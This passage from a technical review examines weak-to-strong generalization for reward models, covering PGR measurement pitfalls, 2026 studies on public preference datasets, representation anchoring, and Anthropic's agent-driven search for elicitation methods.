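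In an earlier study, the same group had found a Gemma reward model that scored "Love" highest and a Llama reward model that scored "Freedom" highest, although one developer had trained both on the same comparisons. The difference also appears in the probabilities that the underlying language models assign to these words before any reward training. Among the instruction-tuned models, it generally grows with model size.

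Christian and colleagues then trained their own pairs of reward models, one from a 3-billion-parameter Llama and one from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, with identical data and settings. On 77,000 comparisons, the difference between the two shrank for about the first third of training, then stopped shrinking. Across runs of different sizes, removing most of the difference took roughly 100,000 comparisons. Even after that many, models built on Qwen still differed from the Llama and Gemma models.

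The gap stayed wide in a pair of models that Yang and colleagues had trained with their text loss, even after more than 630,000 comparisons. That loss is meant to preserve what the base model learned, so it may preserve the leanings as well. Christian and colleagues say a more targeted experiment is needed to be sure.

These leanings could lower the PGR. OpenAI's supervisors and students were pretrained on the same data, so they probably shared many leanings. Human labels can train a leaning out of the ceiling model. But a small supervisor needs a lot of data to lose a leaning, so it may keep some of it, and its labels then won't correct the same leaning in the student. Where this happens, the gap between the student and the ceiling widens.

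The evidence for this is indirect because the tests use one-word answers to questions about values. Models from different families scored similarly on RewardBench despite their leanings, so the effect on ordinary comparisons between chatbot answers may well be small.

### Why a better start can leave the PGR flat

If all three models start from a better checkpoint, all three improve, and the PGR may barely move. Call the old gap between supervisor and ceiling G, and the student's old lead over its supervisor g. If the better start adds a points to the supervisor, b to the student and c to the ceiling, then

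new PGR = (g + b − a) / (G + c − a)

The PGR rises only if the student's gain on its supervisor, b − a, is greater than the old PGR times the ceiling's gain on the supervisor, c − a.

The results on Chatbot Arena choices after finetuning on HelpSteer2 give realistic numbers. Take the 7-billion-parameter model as the supervisor and the 72-billion one as the ceiling. Wang and colleagues trained no weak-to-strong student, so the last row assumes that one would recover 10% of the gap from either start:

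| | Ordinary start | Start from forum votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervisor (7B) | 63.32% | 64.93% |
| Ceiling (72B) | 64.76% | 66.68% |
| Gap | 1.44 points | 1.75 points |
| Student with a PGR of 10% | 63.46% | 65.11% |

The student gets 1.6 points better and overtakes the old ceiling, yet its PGR is still 10%.

The PGR is also very sensitive to how much the student gains. It falls to about 8% if the student gains 1.61 points, as the supervisor did, and rises to about 26% if the student gains 1.92 points, as the ceiling did. That 0.3-point difference is smaller than the standard error of the student's lead over its supervisor, which is about 0.4 points with 10,000 test pairs and a student that disagrees with its supervisor on 15% of them. A real test would need a much wider gap between supervisor and ceiling.

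Part of the improvement also wouldn't carry over to humans supervising stronger models, which is the situation the experiment stands in for. Researchers can start a small model from a better checkpoint, but they can't do the same for a human rater. Only gains that a student makes from the same flawed labels would carry over.

### A direct test

None of the four studies of better starts trained a large model on a smaller one's labels. Burns and colleagues came closest when they gave generative finetuning to both supervisor and student, and the PGR still rose. A direct test could hold the weak labels fixed:

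1. Train one small supervisor from a base model and store its weak labels.
2. Train large students on those same labels from several starts: the base model, a version finetuned on demonstrations, and a version pretrained on forum votes. Add a run from the base model that keeps a text loss on both answers.
3. For each start, train a ceiling model in the same way on human choices.
4. Score the vote-trained model on the test comparisons before it sees any weak labels.

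The last step matters because training on votes alone gives about 63% accuracy on Chatbot Arena choices. A student could beat a supervisor at 62% by keeping what it had learned from the votes, even if the weak labels added nothing or did harm.

With a fixed supervisor, the PGR rises when the student and ceiling improve by the same amount, so the student's shortfall from its own ceiling is a better measure. In the illustration used for the ChatGPT data, a student at 62.8% and a ceiling at 70% leave a shortfall of 7.2 points. If a better starting checkpoint raises both by two points, the shortfall is still 7.2, and the weak labels are probably the cause. If the shortfall drops to 4 points, the student is using the same labels better, and the base model was a large part of the problem.

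Repeating the experiment with a supervisor that also starts from a better checkpoint would show how much of the remaining shortfall comes from the quality of its labels. A supervisor from a different model family would also be worth testing. If shared biases keep students from correcting their supervisors' errors, a Llama student should recover more from a Gemma supervisor than from an equally accurate Llama one.

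## Tests on public preference datasets in 2026

OpenAI's weak result on preferences could be specific to its private comparisons or to the GPT-4 family. In 2024, EleutherAI reran the experiment with open models on the 22 language datasets from 2023 plus a few additions. Students beat their supervisors on all 21 datasets where the scores left room for a difference. But EleutherAI reported no reward-model results, and mentioned reward modeling only as a case where the 2023 gains had been poor. The replication therefore supports the 2023 finding on language tasks, but doesn't show whether the preference result holds for other data and models.

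A broad test on public preference data came in May 2026, when Le and colleagues trained weak-to-strong reward models on six datasets.

### Two model families and six datasets

Three of the datasets concern helpfulness and three concern harmlessness:

| Dataset | Where the preferences come from | Weak labels for the student | Test pairs | Preferred answer is the longer one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
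| Anthropic Helpful | human choices | 57,698 | 2,332 | 59% |
| HelpSteer3 | graded ratings by several people | 8,854 | 915 | 56% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 ratings | 26,874 | 1,728 | 56% |
| Anthropic Harmless | human choices | 21,127 | 2,298 | 43% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | which answer is safer | 13,437 | 1,222 | 38% |
| RAIL | several responsible-AI criteria | 3,931 | 973 | 34% |

The ground truth on UltraFeedback is GPT-4's opinion, so a "ceiling" model there has learned another model's taste.

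Le and colleagues ran the experiment with two pairs of models. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model supervised an 8-billion one, and a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model supervised an 8-billion one. As in 2023, each reward model gave one score per answer, and the student trained on the supervisor's probabilities. All models trained for three epochs with LoRA, which reduces the compute needed for finetuning by freezing a model's weights and training small matrices added to them. The accuracies are averages over three random seeds.

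### Results with naive finetuning

The table gives each student's gain over its supervisor and the gap between supervisor and ceiling, both in percentage points, along with the PGR.

| Models and dataset | Supervisor's accuracy | Student's gain | Gap to ceiling | PGR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, HelpSteer3 | 74.0% | +1.71 | 5.31 | 32% |
| Llama, Anthropic Helpful | 69.5% | +3.13 | 3.17 | 99% |
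| Llama, UltraFeedback | 74.9% | +1.74 | 2.37 | 73% |
| Llama, Anthropic Harmless | 70.0% | +3.09 | 2.52 | 123% |
| Llama, PKU-SafeRLHF | 85.9% | +4.91 | 3.36 | 146% |
| Llama, RAIL | 89.2% | +1.03 | 1.85 | 56% |
| Qwen, HelpSteer3 | 75.7% | −3.06 | 3.49 | −88% |
| Qwen, Anthropic Helpful | 71.1% | +0.45 | 0.26 | 173% |
| Qwen, UltraFeedback | 77.0% | −0.41 | 0.46 | −89% |
| Qwen, Anthropic Harmless | 71.8% | +1.48 | 0.92 | 161% |
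| Qwen, PKU-SafeRLHF | 88.0% | +0.82 | 0.08 | about 1,000% |
| Qwen, RAIL | 89.3% | −0.51 | 2.67 | −19% |

The Llama students' lowest PGR was 32%, about three times the typical figure for OpenAI's reward models in 2023, and their average gain was 2.6 points. The Qwen students gained nothing on average, and on HelpSteer3 the Qwen student scored three points below its teacher.

### When the gap is one test question

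Most of the Qwen PGRs mean very little. On PKU-SafeRLHF, for example, the ceiling is 0.08 points above the supervisor, which is a single comparison in a test set of 1,222. The student's PGR of about 1,000% therefore means that it got about ten more comparisons right than the supervisor.

A one-point error in the student's measured accuracy changes the PGR by 100 divided by the gap. That is 19 percentage points for Llama on HelpSteer3, which is bad but tolerable, and 385 for Qwen on Anthropic Helpful. An error in the supervisor's accuracy affects both the numerator and the denominator of the PGR, so it can make the PGR positive even when the student is worse than its supervisor. If the Qwen supervisor's true accuracy on Anthropic Helpful were half a point higher than measured, the student's gain would be −0.05 and the gap −0.24, giving a PGR of +21%.

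Errors of this size are likely. If student and supervisor disagree on 15% of pairs, as assumed earlier, the standard error of the student's gain ranges from 0.8 points on Anthropic Helpful to 1.3 on HelpSteer3. Averaging over seeds doesn't remove this error, because every seed is tested on the same pairs. Under that assumption, only four of the twelve gains are more than two standard errors from zero. Three are Llama students that improved (on Anthropic Helpful, Anthropic Harmless and PKU-SafeRLHF), and the fourth is the Qwen student that got worse on HelpSteer3. Noisy test labels also shrink the gap.

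Averaging the PGRs makes them more misleading. The six Qwen values average about 194%, which would suggest that the students far exceeded their ceilings, but the students' average gain is −0.2 points.

The student beat the ceiling in five of the twelve settings, which shouldn't happen often if correct labels are better than weak ones. Test noise may explain some of these cases. The ceiling may also have overfitted, since it trained for three epochs on hard, somewhat noisy labels, while the student trained on the supervisor's smoother probabilities. If the ceiling overfitted more than the student, the measured gap between supervisor and ceiling is too small and the PGR too high. Le and colleagues evaluated the final checkpoint in every run instead of selecting an earlier one that might have overfitted less.

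### Measures that hold up better

The simplest fix is to report the student's gain in points, which doesn't depend on the ceiling. Le and colleagues take this measure from *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a theoretical paper that relates the gain to how much the student disagrees with its supervisor. But a two-point gain is excellent when the ceiling is two points away and poor when it is twenty points away, and this measure doesn't distinguish the two cases.

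The student's shortfall from its ceiling, also in points, covers that case. With naive finetuning the shortfall averages 1.0 points over the twelve settings.

The pooled PGR is the sum of the gains divided by the sum of the gaps, so a tiny gap doesn't dominate the result. The pooled PGR is 84% for the Llama students, −16% for the Qwen students and 54% overall.

*Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) proposes a different comparison, the outperforming ratio, which compares the student with the same strong model trained directly on the limited set of correct labels. A ratio below 1 means the student trained on weak labels did worse. This comparison is useful to someone with a labeling budget, but less useful for the problem that weak-to-strong experiments are meant to simulate, where nobody can supply correct labels for the hard cases.

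It also helps to avoid small performance gaps between the weak and strong models. EleutherAI excluded four language datasets on which all its models were nearly perfect. Anthropic chose the two models for its 2026 experiments partly because they differed substantially in performance.

Small gaps don't explain all the results. Four of Le and colleagues' settings have a gap above 3 points, with PGRs of 32%, 99%, 146% and −88%. The students seem to differ in how well they use weak labels, and the number of labels may be one reason. HelpSteer3 and RAIL have the fewest labels, and they gave the smallest gains for the Llama students and the largest losses for the Qwen students. But the datasets also differ in their prompts and raters, so this is only a guess.

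### Testing on a dataset the models never saw

In 2023, the test comparisons came from the same source as the training data. Le and colleagues also tested each reward model, without further training, on the two other datasets in its category, for a total of 24 out-of-distribution tests.

Accuracy fell sharply. The Llama models trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on Anthropic Helpful are a bad case:

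| Model tested on Anthropic Helpful | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Supervisor, trained on HelpSteer3 | 53.0% |
| Naive student, trained on the supervisor's labels | 54.4% |
| Ceiling, trained on correct HelpSteer3 labels | 61.0% |
| Strong model, trained on correct Anthropic Helpful labels | 72.6% |

In the Anthropic Helpful dataset, people preferred the longer answer 59% of the time, so a rule that always picks the longer answer would probably beat both the supervisor and the student.

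The student scores 18.2 points lower than the strong model trained on the right dataset. Moving between datasets accounts for 11.7 of those points, which is the gap between the two models trained on correct labels. The weak labels account for the other 6.6 points.

Over all 24 tests, the naive student falls short by an average of 6.4 points. The change of dataset accounts for 5.2 of these points, which would remain even if the student had trained on correct labels for its own dataset. Weak labels account for the other 1.2. The choice of training dataset also affected the reward heads of Pukdee and colleagues, which had no weak supervisor.

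The naive student beat its supervisor in 22 of Le and colleagues' 24 tests, tied once and lost once by 0.04 points. Its average lead was 2.4 points, twice its 1.2-point lead on the training source, and the pooled PGR rose from 54% to 68%. These results suggest a milder conclusion than the one Le and colleagues lean toward, which is that weak-to-strong gains don't transfer. All the models did worse on unfamiliar comparisons, but the small supervisors' accuracy fell most. One plausible reason is that a small model relies more on cues specific to its training set, and the larger student copies only some of them.

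Some methods gain on other datasets by giving up accuracy on the source. Le and colleagues therefore define a net transfer score:

net transfer = (lead over the supervisor on the new dataset) − (any loss to the supervisor on the source dataset)

In SEAM, an earlier method, the strong model writes rationales based on general principles, and the weak model then picks the label. With Llama models trained on HelpSteer3, the SEAM student scored 10 points above its supervisor on Anthropic Helpful but 15.7 points below it on HelpSteer3, for a net score of −5.7. This may be because SEAM's labels reflect general judgments of quality and miss the conventions of HelpSteer3's raters.

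The confidence loss, which worked well on language tasks in 2023, did no better here than it had on ChatGPT's comparisons. On test data from the training source, it beat naive finetuning in six of twelve settings, and its average gain was 0.65 points, against 1.2 for naive finetuning. On other datasets the two methods were about equal.

### Anchoring the student to its starting point

Le and colleagues suspect that training on one dataset's weak labels pulls the student's internal representation towards features that matter only in that dataset. Their remedy, representation anchoring, limits how far the representation can move:

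1. Keep a frozen copy of the student as it was before any training on weak labels.
2. Run each answer through both the student and the frozen copy.
3. Compare their last-layer hidden states at every token of the answer, and add a penalty for the difference.

The loss is

loss = (weak-label loss) + λ · [D(answer 1) + D(answer 2)]

D = (1 / (T · d)) · Σₜ ‖hₜ − h′ₜ‖²

where T is the number of tokens in the answer, d is the length of a hidden state, hₜ is the student's hidden state at token t, and h′ₜ is the frozen copy's. D is the average squared change per number in the hidden state. Tokens of the prompt don't count. After training, the researchers discard the frozen copy, so scoring costs nothing extra. Training took about 14% longer.

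*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives a theoretical reason why this might work. In its model, the student has a hard skill from pretraining that its teacher lacks, and the teacher supplies an easier, specialized one. A single training step on the teacher's labels adds the easy skill and keeps the hard one, but training for too long can make the student forget the hard skill.

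Anchored students beat naive ones on the training source in eleven of twelve settings and tied in the other. On average they matched their ceilings. On other datasets they beat naive students in 17 or 18 of the 24 tests, depending on which of the study's two main tables one uses, since a few entries differ by up to a point. The average shortfall fell from 6.4 to 5.5 points. Almost all of that improvement came from the part caused by weak labels, which shrank from 1.2 points to 0.2. Anchoring did little to reduce the part caused by differences between datasets, and it isn't clear that any change to the student's loss could.

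Anchoring also helped the reward models slightly when they had to pick the best of four answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, where guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Llama students trained on HelpSteer3 picked the best answer 48.9% of the time with anchoring and 45.2% without. The gain was 1.1 points for students trained on Anthropic Helpful and 1.9 points for those trained on UltraFeedback.

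The best setting was λ = 0.0001, the smallest of the three values that Le and colleagues tried. If every number in the hidden states shifted by 1, the penalty would add only 0.0002 to a weak-label loss that is typically around 0.6. Surprisingly, this small penalty raised accuracy on Anthropic Helpful by nearly seven points. With λ = 0 the method is naive finetuning, so accuracy must peak between 0 and 0.001, and the best value could well be smaller than any they tested.

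### Is it just gentler training?

Anything that keeps finetuning from moving the model too far might help in the same way. Le and colleagues tested four such controls on the Llama models trained on HelpSteer3. Early stopping halts training when accuracy on held-out HelpSteer3 data stops improving. A lower LoRA rank, 8 in place of 16, gives the added matrices less capacity. Weight interpolation trains normally and then keeps only three quarters of the change. L2-SP penalizes the weights themselves for moving, where anchoring penalizes the hidden states. The table gives each student's lead over the supervisor in points, with the ceiling for comparison:

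| Method | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naive finetuning | 1.7 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Early stopping | 2.5 | 3.8 | 6.3 |
| LoRA with rank 8 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| Weight interpolation | 1.4 | 4.1 | 5.3 |
| L2-SP | 2.7 | 4.2 | 9.0 |
| Anchoring | 3.6 | 8.2 | 7.9 |
| Ceiling (correct HelpSteer3 labels) | 5.3 | 8.0 | 9.6 |

All four controls transferred better than naive finetuning, so much of the benefit does come from some kind of restraint. L2-SP came closest to anchoring. With a weaker penalty than the one in the table, it beat the supervisor by 6.2 points on Anthropic Helpful and 7.6 on UltraFeedback, an average of 6.9, compared with 8.1 for anchoring. The 1.2-point difference is about two standard errors under the assumption used above. It may slightly overstate anchoring's advantage, because Le and colleagues chose λ for anchoring in this same setting.

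The Qwen models trained on HelpSteer3 are a harder test because the naive student scored 3.1 points below its supervisor. Early stopping and the lower rank widened the gap slightly, to 3.8 and 3.7 points, while anchoring put the student 0.3 points above the supervisor. This is better evidence that anchoring does something that shorter or weaker training doesn't, though Le and colleagues didn't run L2-SP on the Qwen models.

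They also checked whether anchoring preserves information about preferences, using the kind of linear probe described earlier. They froze three Llama students trained on HelpSteer3's weak labels and fitted a probe to each with correct labels:

| Student | Probe on HelpSteer3 | Student's own accuracy on HelpSteer3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Naive | 71.1% | 75.7% |
| Confidence loss | 70.2% | 71.9% |
| Anchored | 75.2% | 77.6% |

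The probe recovered more information from the anchored student, as the explanation predicts. But in all three cases it did worse than the student's own scoring head, which is also linear and trained only on weak labels. A well-fitted probe should have at least matched that head, so these probes probably understate what the representations contain. On OpenAI's language tasks, by contrast, the probe clearly outperformed the student. These results don't suggest that the same holds for preferences, but the probes seem too weak to rule it out.

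### Where anchoring fails

The clearest failure is the Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on Anthropic Helpful. The supervisor scored 59.4%, the naive student matched it, and the anchored student scored 56.8%. Changing λ or anchoring a middle layer didn't help. Even the ceiling model, trained on correct labels, scored only 58.4%. The preferences Qwen learned from HelpSteer3's raters seem not to match those of Anthropic's crowdworkers, so a student that learns them well will still do badly on Anthropic Helpful.

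Performance gap recovered (PGR) would give absurd results on this test because the ceiling scores 1.0 points below the supervisor. The anchored student is the worst of the models, at 2.6 points below the supervisor, but dividing one negative gap by the other would give it a PGR of 253%. The naive student, which scores almost the same as the supervisor, would get 4%.

Anchoring also cut the Llama student's lead from 4.6 to 2.1 points when the student trained on Anthropic Helpful and was scored on HelpSteer3. Accuracy on the training source, where anchoring almost always helped, would not have predicted these cases. EleutherAI, whose language results also varied a lot between datasets, similarly argued that people supervising a stronger model would still need some trustworthy labels to check whether it had generalized as they wanted.

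If salience works like a prior belief in the right answer, anything that keeps the student near that prior should help. EleutherAI had tried a related idea on language tasks. It had the trained student relabel its own training data, then trained a fresh copy on the new labels. Doing this twice brought no consistent improvement. Anchoring did better, possibly because it keeps the student near its starting point more directly, but nobody has compared the two methods on the same data.

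### A supervisor on unfamiliar ground

Le and colleagues changed the dataset at test time. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when the supervisor has to label unfamiliar material, as when a radiologist reads scans from a new machine. In image classification, they tested photographs corrupted in 19 ways, such as by blur or frost, and the student did worse than its supervisor on 11 of them.

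In the preference experiment, a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen reward model trained on helpfulness comparisons labeled harmlessness comparisons for a 7-billion-parameter model. The larger model was trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a chatbot more likely to write the preferred answers, and not as a reward model. The score was a win rate, the share of prompts on which GPT-4o judged the model's answer more harmless than a baseline answer.

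| Supervisor trained on | Supervisor | Naive student | Ceiling | PGR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness (unfamiliar) | 59.8% | 61.4% | 67.0% | 22% |
| Harmlessness (familiar) | 59.8% | 61.5% | 67.0% | 23% |

The win rates in the two rows differ by about one of the 1,000 test prompts, but this doesn't rule out damage from unfamiliar comparisons. A win rate on that many prompts has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and the student in the first row trained on three times as many comparisons, which may have hidden a loss. Naive finetuning recovered only about a fifth of the performance gap, even though the gap was a sizable seven points. This PGR is closer to OpenAI's result than to the Llama results of 2026.

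In another test, the supervisor learned from comparisons of summaries, then labeled pairs of answers by how human-like they sounded. The naive student recovered 41% of a 25-point gap. A large model can presumably recognize whether an answer sounds human more easily than whether people will find it harmless.

Jeon and colleagues' method, RAVEN, raised the PGR on harmlessness from 22% to 59% with the unfamiliar supervisor and from 23% to 53% with the familiar one. It trains three supervisors that differ only in their random seeds. The student first learns from the comparisons on which all three agree. Training then alternates between updating the student and reweighting the supervisors, giving more weight to those whose labels best match the student's current predictions. In the image experiments, the highest weight usually went to the supervisor that was most accurate on the new data, although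 training had no access to correct labels.

The student uses its own judgment to pick among its supervisors, so, as with the confidence loss, it must already be right more often than wrong. The early phase on agreed cases is meant to get it to that point. Simple averaging of the three supervisors gave 41% with the unfamiliar supervisors and 22% with the familiar ones. With a standard error of 1.5 points of win rate, it is hard to say how much of the gain comes from the learned weights.

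### Differences from the 2023 experiment

Le and colleagues didn't set out to replicate OpenAI's result, and their experiments differ from it in several ways that could raise the PGR.

The Llama models are instruction-tuned releases, already trained to act as assistants, and the Qwen models appear to be too, since Qwen publishes its base models under separate names. Burns and colleagues used base models in 2023. If pretraining alone is a poor starting point, the 2026 students had an advantage over the 2023 ones.

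The supervisor was also much closer in size to the student, with an eighth of the student's parameters for Llama and about a fifth for Qwen. If pretraining compute grows with the square of the parameter count, as EleutherAI's rule of thumb has it, the student would have used about 64 times as much compute as the supervisor for Llama and 22 times as much for Qwen. Compute varied by a factor of ten million across the OpenAI series. The smaller gap probably matters less than it seems, because in 2023 the PGR on preferences was low even for models of similar size.

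LoRA limits how much a student can change, which might stop it from copying its supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues briefly tried low-rank updates and saw no improvement. In Le and colleagues' control, a lower rank didn't help on the training source either.

The comparisons are public, so the developers of the Llama and Qwen models may have trained on some of them. Some are also easier than OpenAI's. On PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL, the supervisors were right on 86% to 89% of pairs, compared with a little over 60% for OpenAI's weakest reward models. Questions about which of two answers is safer often have a clear right answer, as science questions do.

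These differences can't explain why the Llama and Qwen students diverged, since both pairs share them. The Qwen supervisor was more accurate than the Llama supervisor on all six datasets, and the ceilings were similar, so the Qwen student had less to gain. That explains small gains but not the loss on HelpSteer3, where the gap was 3.5 points.

Training the base versions of the same model pairs on the same weak labels would show how much instruction tuning contributed. Le and colleagues report that one of their Llama runs took about four minutes, so the experiment would take little time.

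## Anthropic's 2026 chat-preference testbed and what the pretrained model already knows

Instruction tuning may have given Le and colleagues' students a head start. That would fit the third explanation for the weak reward-modeling gains, which concerns what a model has learned in pretraining. On language benchmarks, the student may already know the task, so flawed labels only have to indicate which task it is. It may have a much vaguer idea of what people want from a chatbot, and would then have to learn part of the concept from the labels, along with their errors.

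A study Anthropic published in April 2026 gives a better view of this, because its student was a plain pretrained model and its tasks covered mathematics and code as well as chat preferences.

### What five flawed examples can do

Burns and colleagues tried prompting on language tasks with five weakly labeled examples, as well as with five correctly labeled ones. Small students did badly with the weakly labeled prompts. The largest students did at least about as well as with naive finetuning on weak labels, but finetuning with the confidence loss usually still worked better.

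If the supervisor is right 65% of the time, all five labels are correct in only about 12% of prompts, and the average prompt has between one and two errors. A student that still does well must be using the examples mainly to identify the task.

The OpenAI researchers worried that their language results were too optimistic because the pretraining text contained similar questions, which they call pretraining leakage. They conjecture that leakage helps prompting more than finetuning, because a prompt works best when it resembles text the model assigns high probability.

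### When a sense of preference appears

The pretraining snapshots that Yao and colleagues tested give an idea of how early a model learns something useful about preferences. For roughly the first 15 of Pythia's 154 snapshots, students trained on weak labels for helpfulness essentially failed to beat their supervisor. Pythia's developers saved snapshots more often at the start and then every 1,000 steps, so the 15th comes after about 4,000 of 143,000 steps, under 3% of pretraining.

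The model therefore seems to learn roughly what people prefer early in pretraining, probably along with basic competence in English. Yao and colleagues attribute the later plateau in the students' accuracy to errors in the weak labels, but it could also mean that further pretraining on web text adds little about preferences. Plotting the ceiling model's accuracy for each snapshot would help to distinguish these explanations. If it kept rising while the students' accuracy stayed flat, that would point to the labels.

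*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* gives a rough measure of what partial knowledge is worth. In its model, d numbers describe each answer, but only a subspace of s dimensions matters for the task. Both models know the subspace from pretraining, and neither knows the direction within it that people reward. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of examples each model needs to find the direction is

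weak model, correct labels: d^(p/2) · s^((p−2)/2)

strong model, weak labels: s^(3/2)

where p is larger when the direction is harder to detect. With d = 10,000, s = 100 and p = 4, the weak model needs ten billion examples and the strong one a thousand. If pretraining hadn't narrowed the search at all, so that s = d, the strong model would need a million.

These numbers make the theorem look more encouraging for reward models than it is. It assumes the supervisor has already found the direction to within an error of about 1/√s, or 10% in the example, and it doesn't guarantee that the student gets any closer than the supervisor. A reward model that is right 62% of the time may have a much larger error.

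### Three testbeds with the same baseline

For the April 2026 study, Wen and colleagues had a 0.5-billion-parameter chat model, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, supervise a 4-billion-parameter base model, Qwen3-4B-Base. They built three testbeds, each of which asks for a two-way judgment:

| Testbed | Training and in-distribution test | Out-of-distribution test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which chat answer is better | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, two public tests of reward models |
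| Is this math solution correct | questions from DAPO-Math-17K | questions from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a US school competition |
| Is this program correct | easy to medium problems from TACO, a programming collection | medium-hard to very hard TACO problems |

The researchers tried to prevent models from solving the tasks with memorized pretraining text. They also removed patterns that would let a model guess the answers, for example by balancing right and wrong programs at every level of difficulty.

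Two of them then spent seven days tuning four earlier methods. The first was naive finetuning, and the second trained only on the supervisor's confident labels. The third ignored the supervisor and elicited labels from the student's own untrained predictions. The fourth used reinforcement learning to teach the student to write critiques that help the weak supervisor judge. The best PGR on chat preferences, over both kinds of test data, was 0.23, a little below the 0.32 that Le and colleagues' Llama student reached on HelpSteer3.

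Most baselines also scored around 0.2 on math and code. Anthropic describes a later coding result of 0.47 as double the human baseline, so the best hand-tuned method on code must have reached about 0.23, the same as on chat.

In this study, chat preferences were no harder to elicit than correctness, whereas in 2023 the language tasks did about five times as well as preferences. This is the result one would expect if leakage had raised the 2023 language results, because guarding against memorized answers would bring the other tasks down to the level of preferences. The language benchmarks would then have been the unusual case in 2023.

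Another possibility is that a model with 4 billion parameters can't tell whether a long solution is correct without working through it, while many of the 2023 questions needed only recall. The student would then have little latent skill to elicit on any of the three testbeds. Training the same two Qwen models on the 2023 language datasets would be an easy check. A PGR near 0.5 there would mean that the type of task matters, and a PGR near 0.2 would mean that small students recover little of the performance gap on any task.

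### What the agents found

Wen and colleagues next gave the problem to nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 working as research agents. Each agent had its own workspace, a vague starting direction such as reweighting the data, and a forum for sharing findings. The agents could send predictions to a server that returned a PGR, but they could not see the correct labels. After five days and 800 combined hours of work, costing about $18,000, their best method reached a PGR of 0.97 on chat preferences. A second team without assigned directions soon settled on a few similar ideas and reached almost three times the human baseline.

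The researchers describe five of the methods in detail:

| Method | PGR on chat | What it uses from the student itself |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency probe with an evolution strategy | 0.93 | a direction in its hidden states, then its own confidence |
| Posterior labels | 0.78 | its untrained opinion of which answer is better |
| Overlap density | 0.75 | whether its internal representation predicts the weak label |
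| Confidence curriculum | 0.68 | nothing, only the supervisor's confidence |
| Learnability smoothing | 0.62 | how quickly its loss on each example falls |

The three highest-scoring methods rely on how the student already represents or judges the answers. This suggests that a pretrained 4-billion-parameter model has usable preferences, which naive finetuning on weak labels mostly fails to bring out.

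### The consistency probe

The student in this method reads both answers in one prompt and predicts which is better. Its prediction can therefore depend on the order of the answers, and the method uses that to look for a preference without labels. The agents ran these steps with 16 random seeds:

1. Show the untrained student every training comparison in both orders and record its hidden states.
2. At each layer, fit a linear probe by contrast-consistent search (CCS), and keep the layer with the lowest loss.
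3. Give the probe a sign. CCS finds a direction but can't tell which end means "better", so the agents chose the end that agrees with the weak labels more often than not.
4. Weight each comparison. If the probe and the weak label agree, the weight is the higher of their two confidences. If they disagree, it is a small fraction of the lower one.
5. Resample the data by these weights and train the student for one pass on the weak labels, with both answer orders.
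6. Improve the student further with an evolution strategy, which uses no labels.

The CCS loss in step 2 has two parts, as Canavan and colleagues describe: one for consistency and one for confidence. In its usual form it is

loss = [p₁ − (1 − p₂)]² + min(p₁, p₂)²

where p₁ is the predicted probability that the answer shown first is better, and p₂ is the same prediction after the two answers swap places. A good judge who gives 0.9 in one order should give 0.1 in the other, for a loss of 0.01. A probe that always says 0.5 has a loss of 0.25, because it is consistent but never confident. A probe that says 0.9 in both orders simply likes whichever answer comes first, and its loss is 1.45.

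An evolution strategy improves a model by trial and error instead of by computing gradients. The agents added a small random change δ to the student's LoRA weights θ, and in a separate trial subtracted it. They scored both versions on 200 unlabeled training comparisons and then moved the weights towards the version that did better:

θ ← θ + η · (F₊ − F₋) / (2σ) · δ

Here F₊ and F₋ are the two scores, σ is the typical size of the random change, and η sets the step length. The score is the average over the comparisons of

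(1 − |p₁ − (1 − p₂)|) · |2p₁ − 1|

The first factor rewards giving the same verdict in both orders, and the second rewards confidence. With p₁ = 0.8 and p₂ = 0.3, the score is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. A student that outputs 0.9 in both orders scores 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. For the final prediction, the method averages over both orders, discards the most extreme results among the 16 seeds, and averages the rest.

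The method uses the weak labels only in steps 3 to 5, to determine which end of the probe means "better" and to give the student a starting point. The rest relies on the student's own judgments. Burns and colleagues proposed something similar in 2023, listing consistency among the properties that good generalization should have and that researchers might measure without correct labels.

However, a student that always picks the longer answer with full confidence gets a perfect score of 1, because the score doesn't measure answer quality. The evolution strategy should therefore strengthen whichever rule the student already leans towards after step 5, so a good result depends on that rule being close to what people prefer. The score also rewards confidence on pairs where neither answer is better, which are common in preference data. Canavan and colleagues tested a similar situation by mixing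 math problems with political opinions, hoping that methods would be confident only about the math. None of the methods they tried did this reliably.

The probe may also contribute less than its place in the method suggests. In an earlier test on the Alpaca comparisons, CCS probes were right only 53% of the time. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time and its errors are independent of such a probe's, the labels they agree on are 63% correct, compared with 74% if the probe were right 65% of the time. So either the probe works much better on the Qwen model and the HelpSteer data, or later steps account for most of the gain.

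Some of that gain might come from removing an order bias that OpenAI's reward models never had. Those models scored each answer separately and subtracted the scores, and σ(r₂ − r₁) always equals 1 − σ(r₁ − r₂). Their predictions didn't depend on the order of the answers even before training, so neither a reward for consistency nor averaging over orders would have helped them.

Wen and colleagues don't report giving the ceiling model the same averaging over 16 seeds and both answer orders. If it had neither, some of the 0.93 comes from averaging, which would also help a model trained on correct labels. OpenAI's researchers avoided this problem by giving the ceiling models generative finetuning too.

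### Posterior labels

The method that scored 0.78 uses the student's opinion more directly. It treats the weak label as testimony from an unreliable witness and combines it with what the untrained student thinks:

1. Ask the base model which answer is better, using several prompt wordings and both answer orders, for example three wordings and two orders. Each time, record the margin, log P(A) − log P(B), between the two possible replies.
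2. Convert the margins into a prior probability that answer A is better.
3. Estimate how reliable the supervisor is on each pair from its confidence, the average and spread of the margins, and whether the margins agree with the weak label. The estimate consists of two numbers: how often the supervisor picks A when A is better, and how often it picks A when B is better. The agents fitted both without correct labels, by choosing the values that make the observed weak labels most probable.
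4. Combine the prior and the weak label with Bayes' rule, and train the student on the result.
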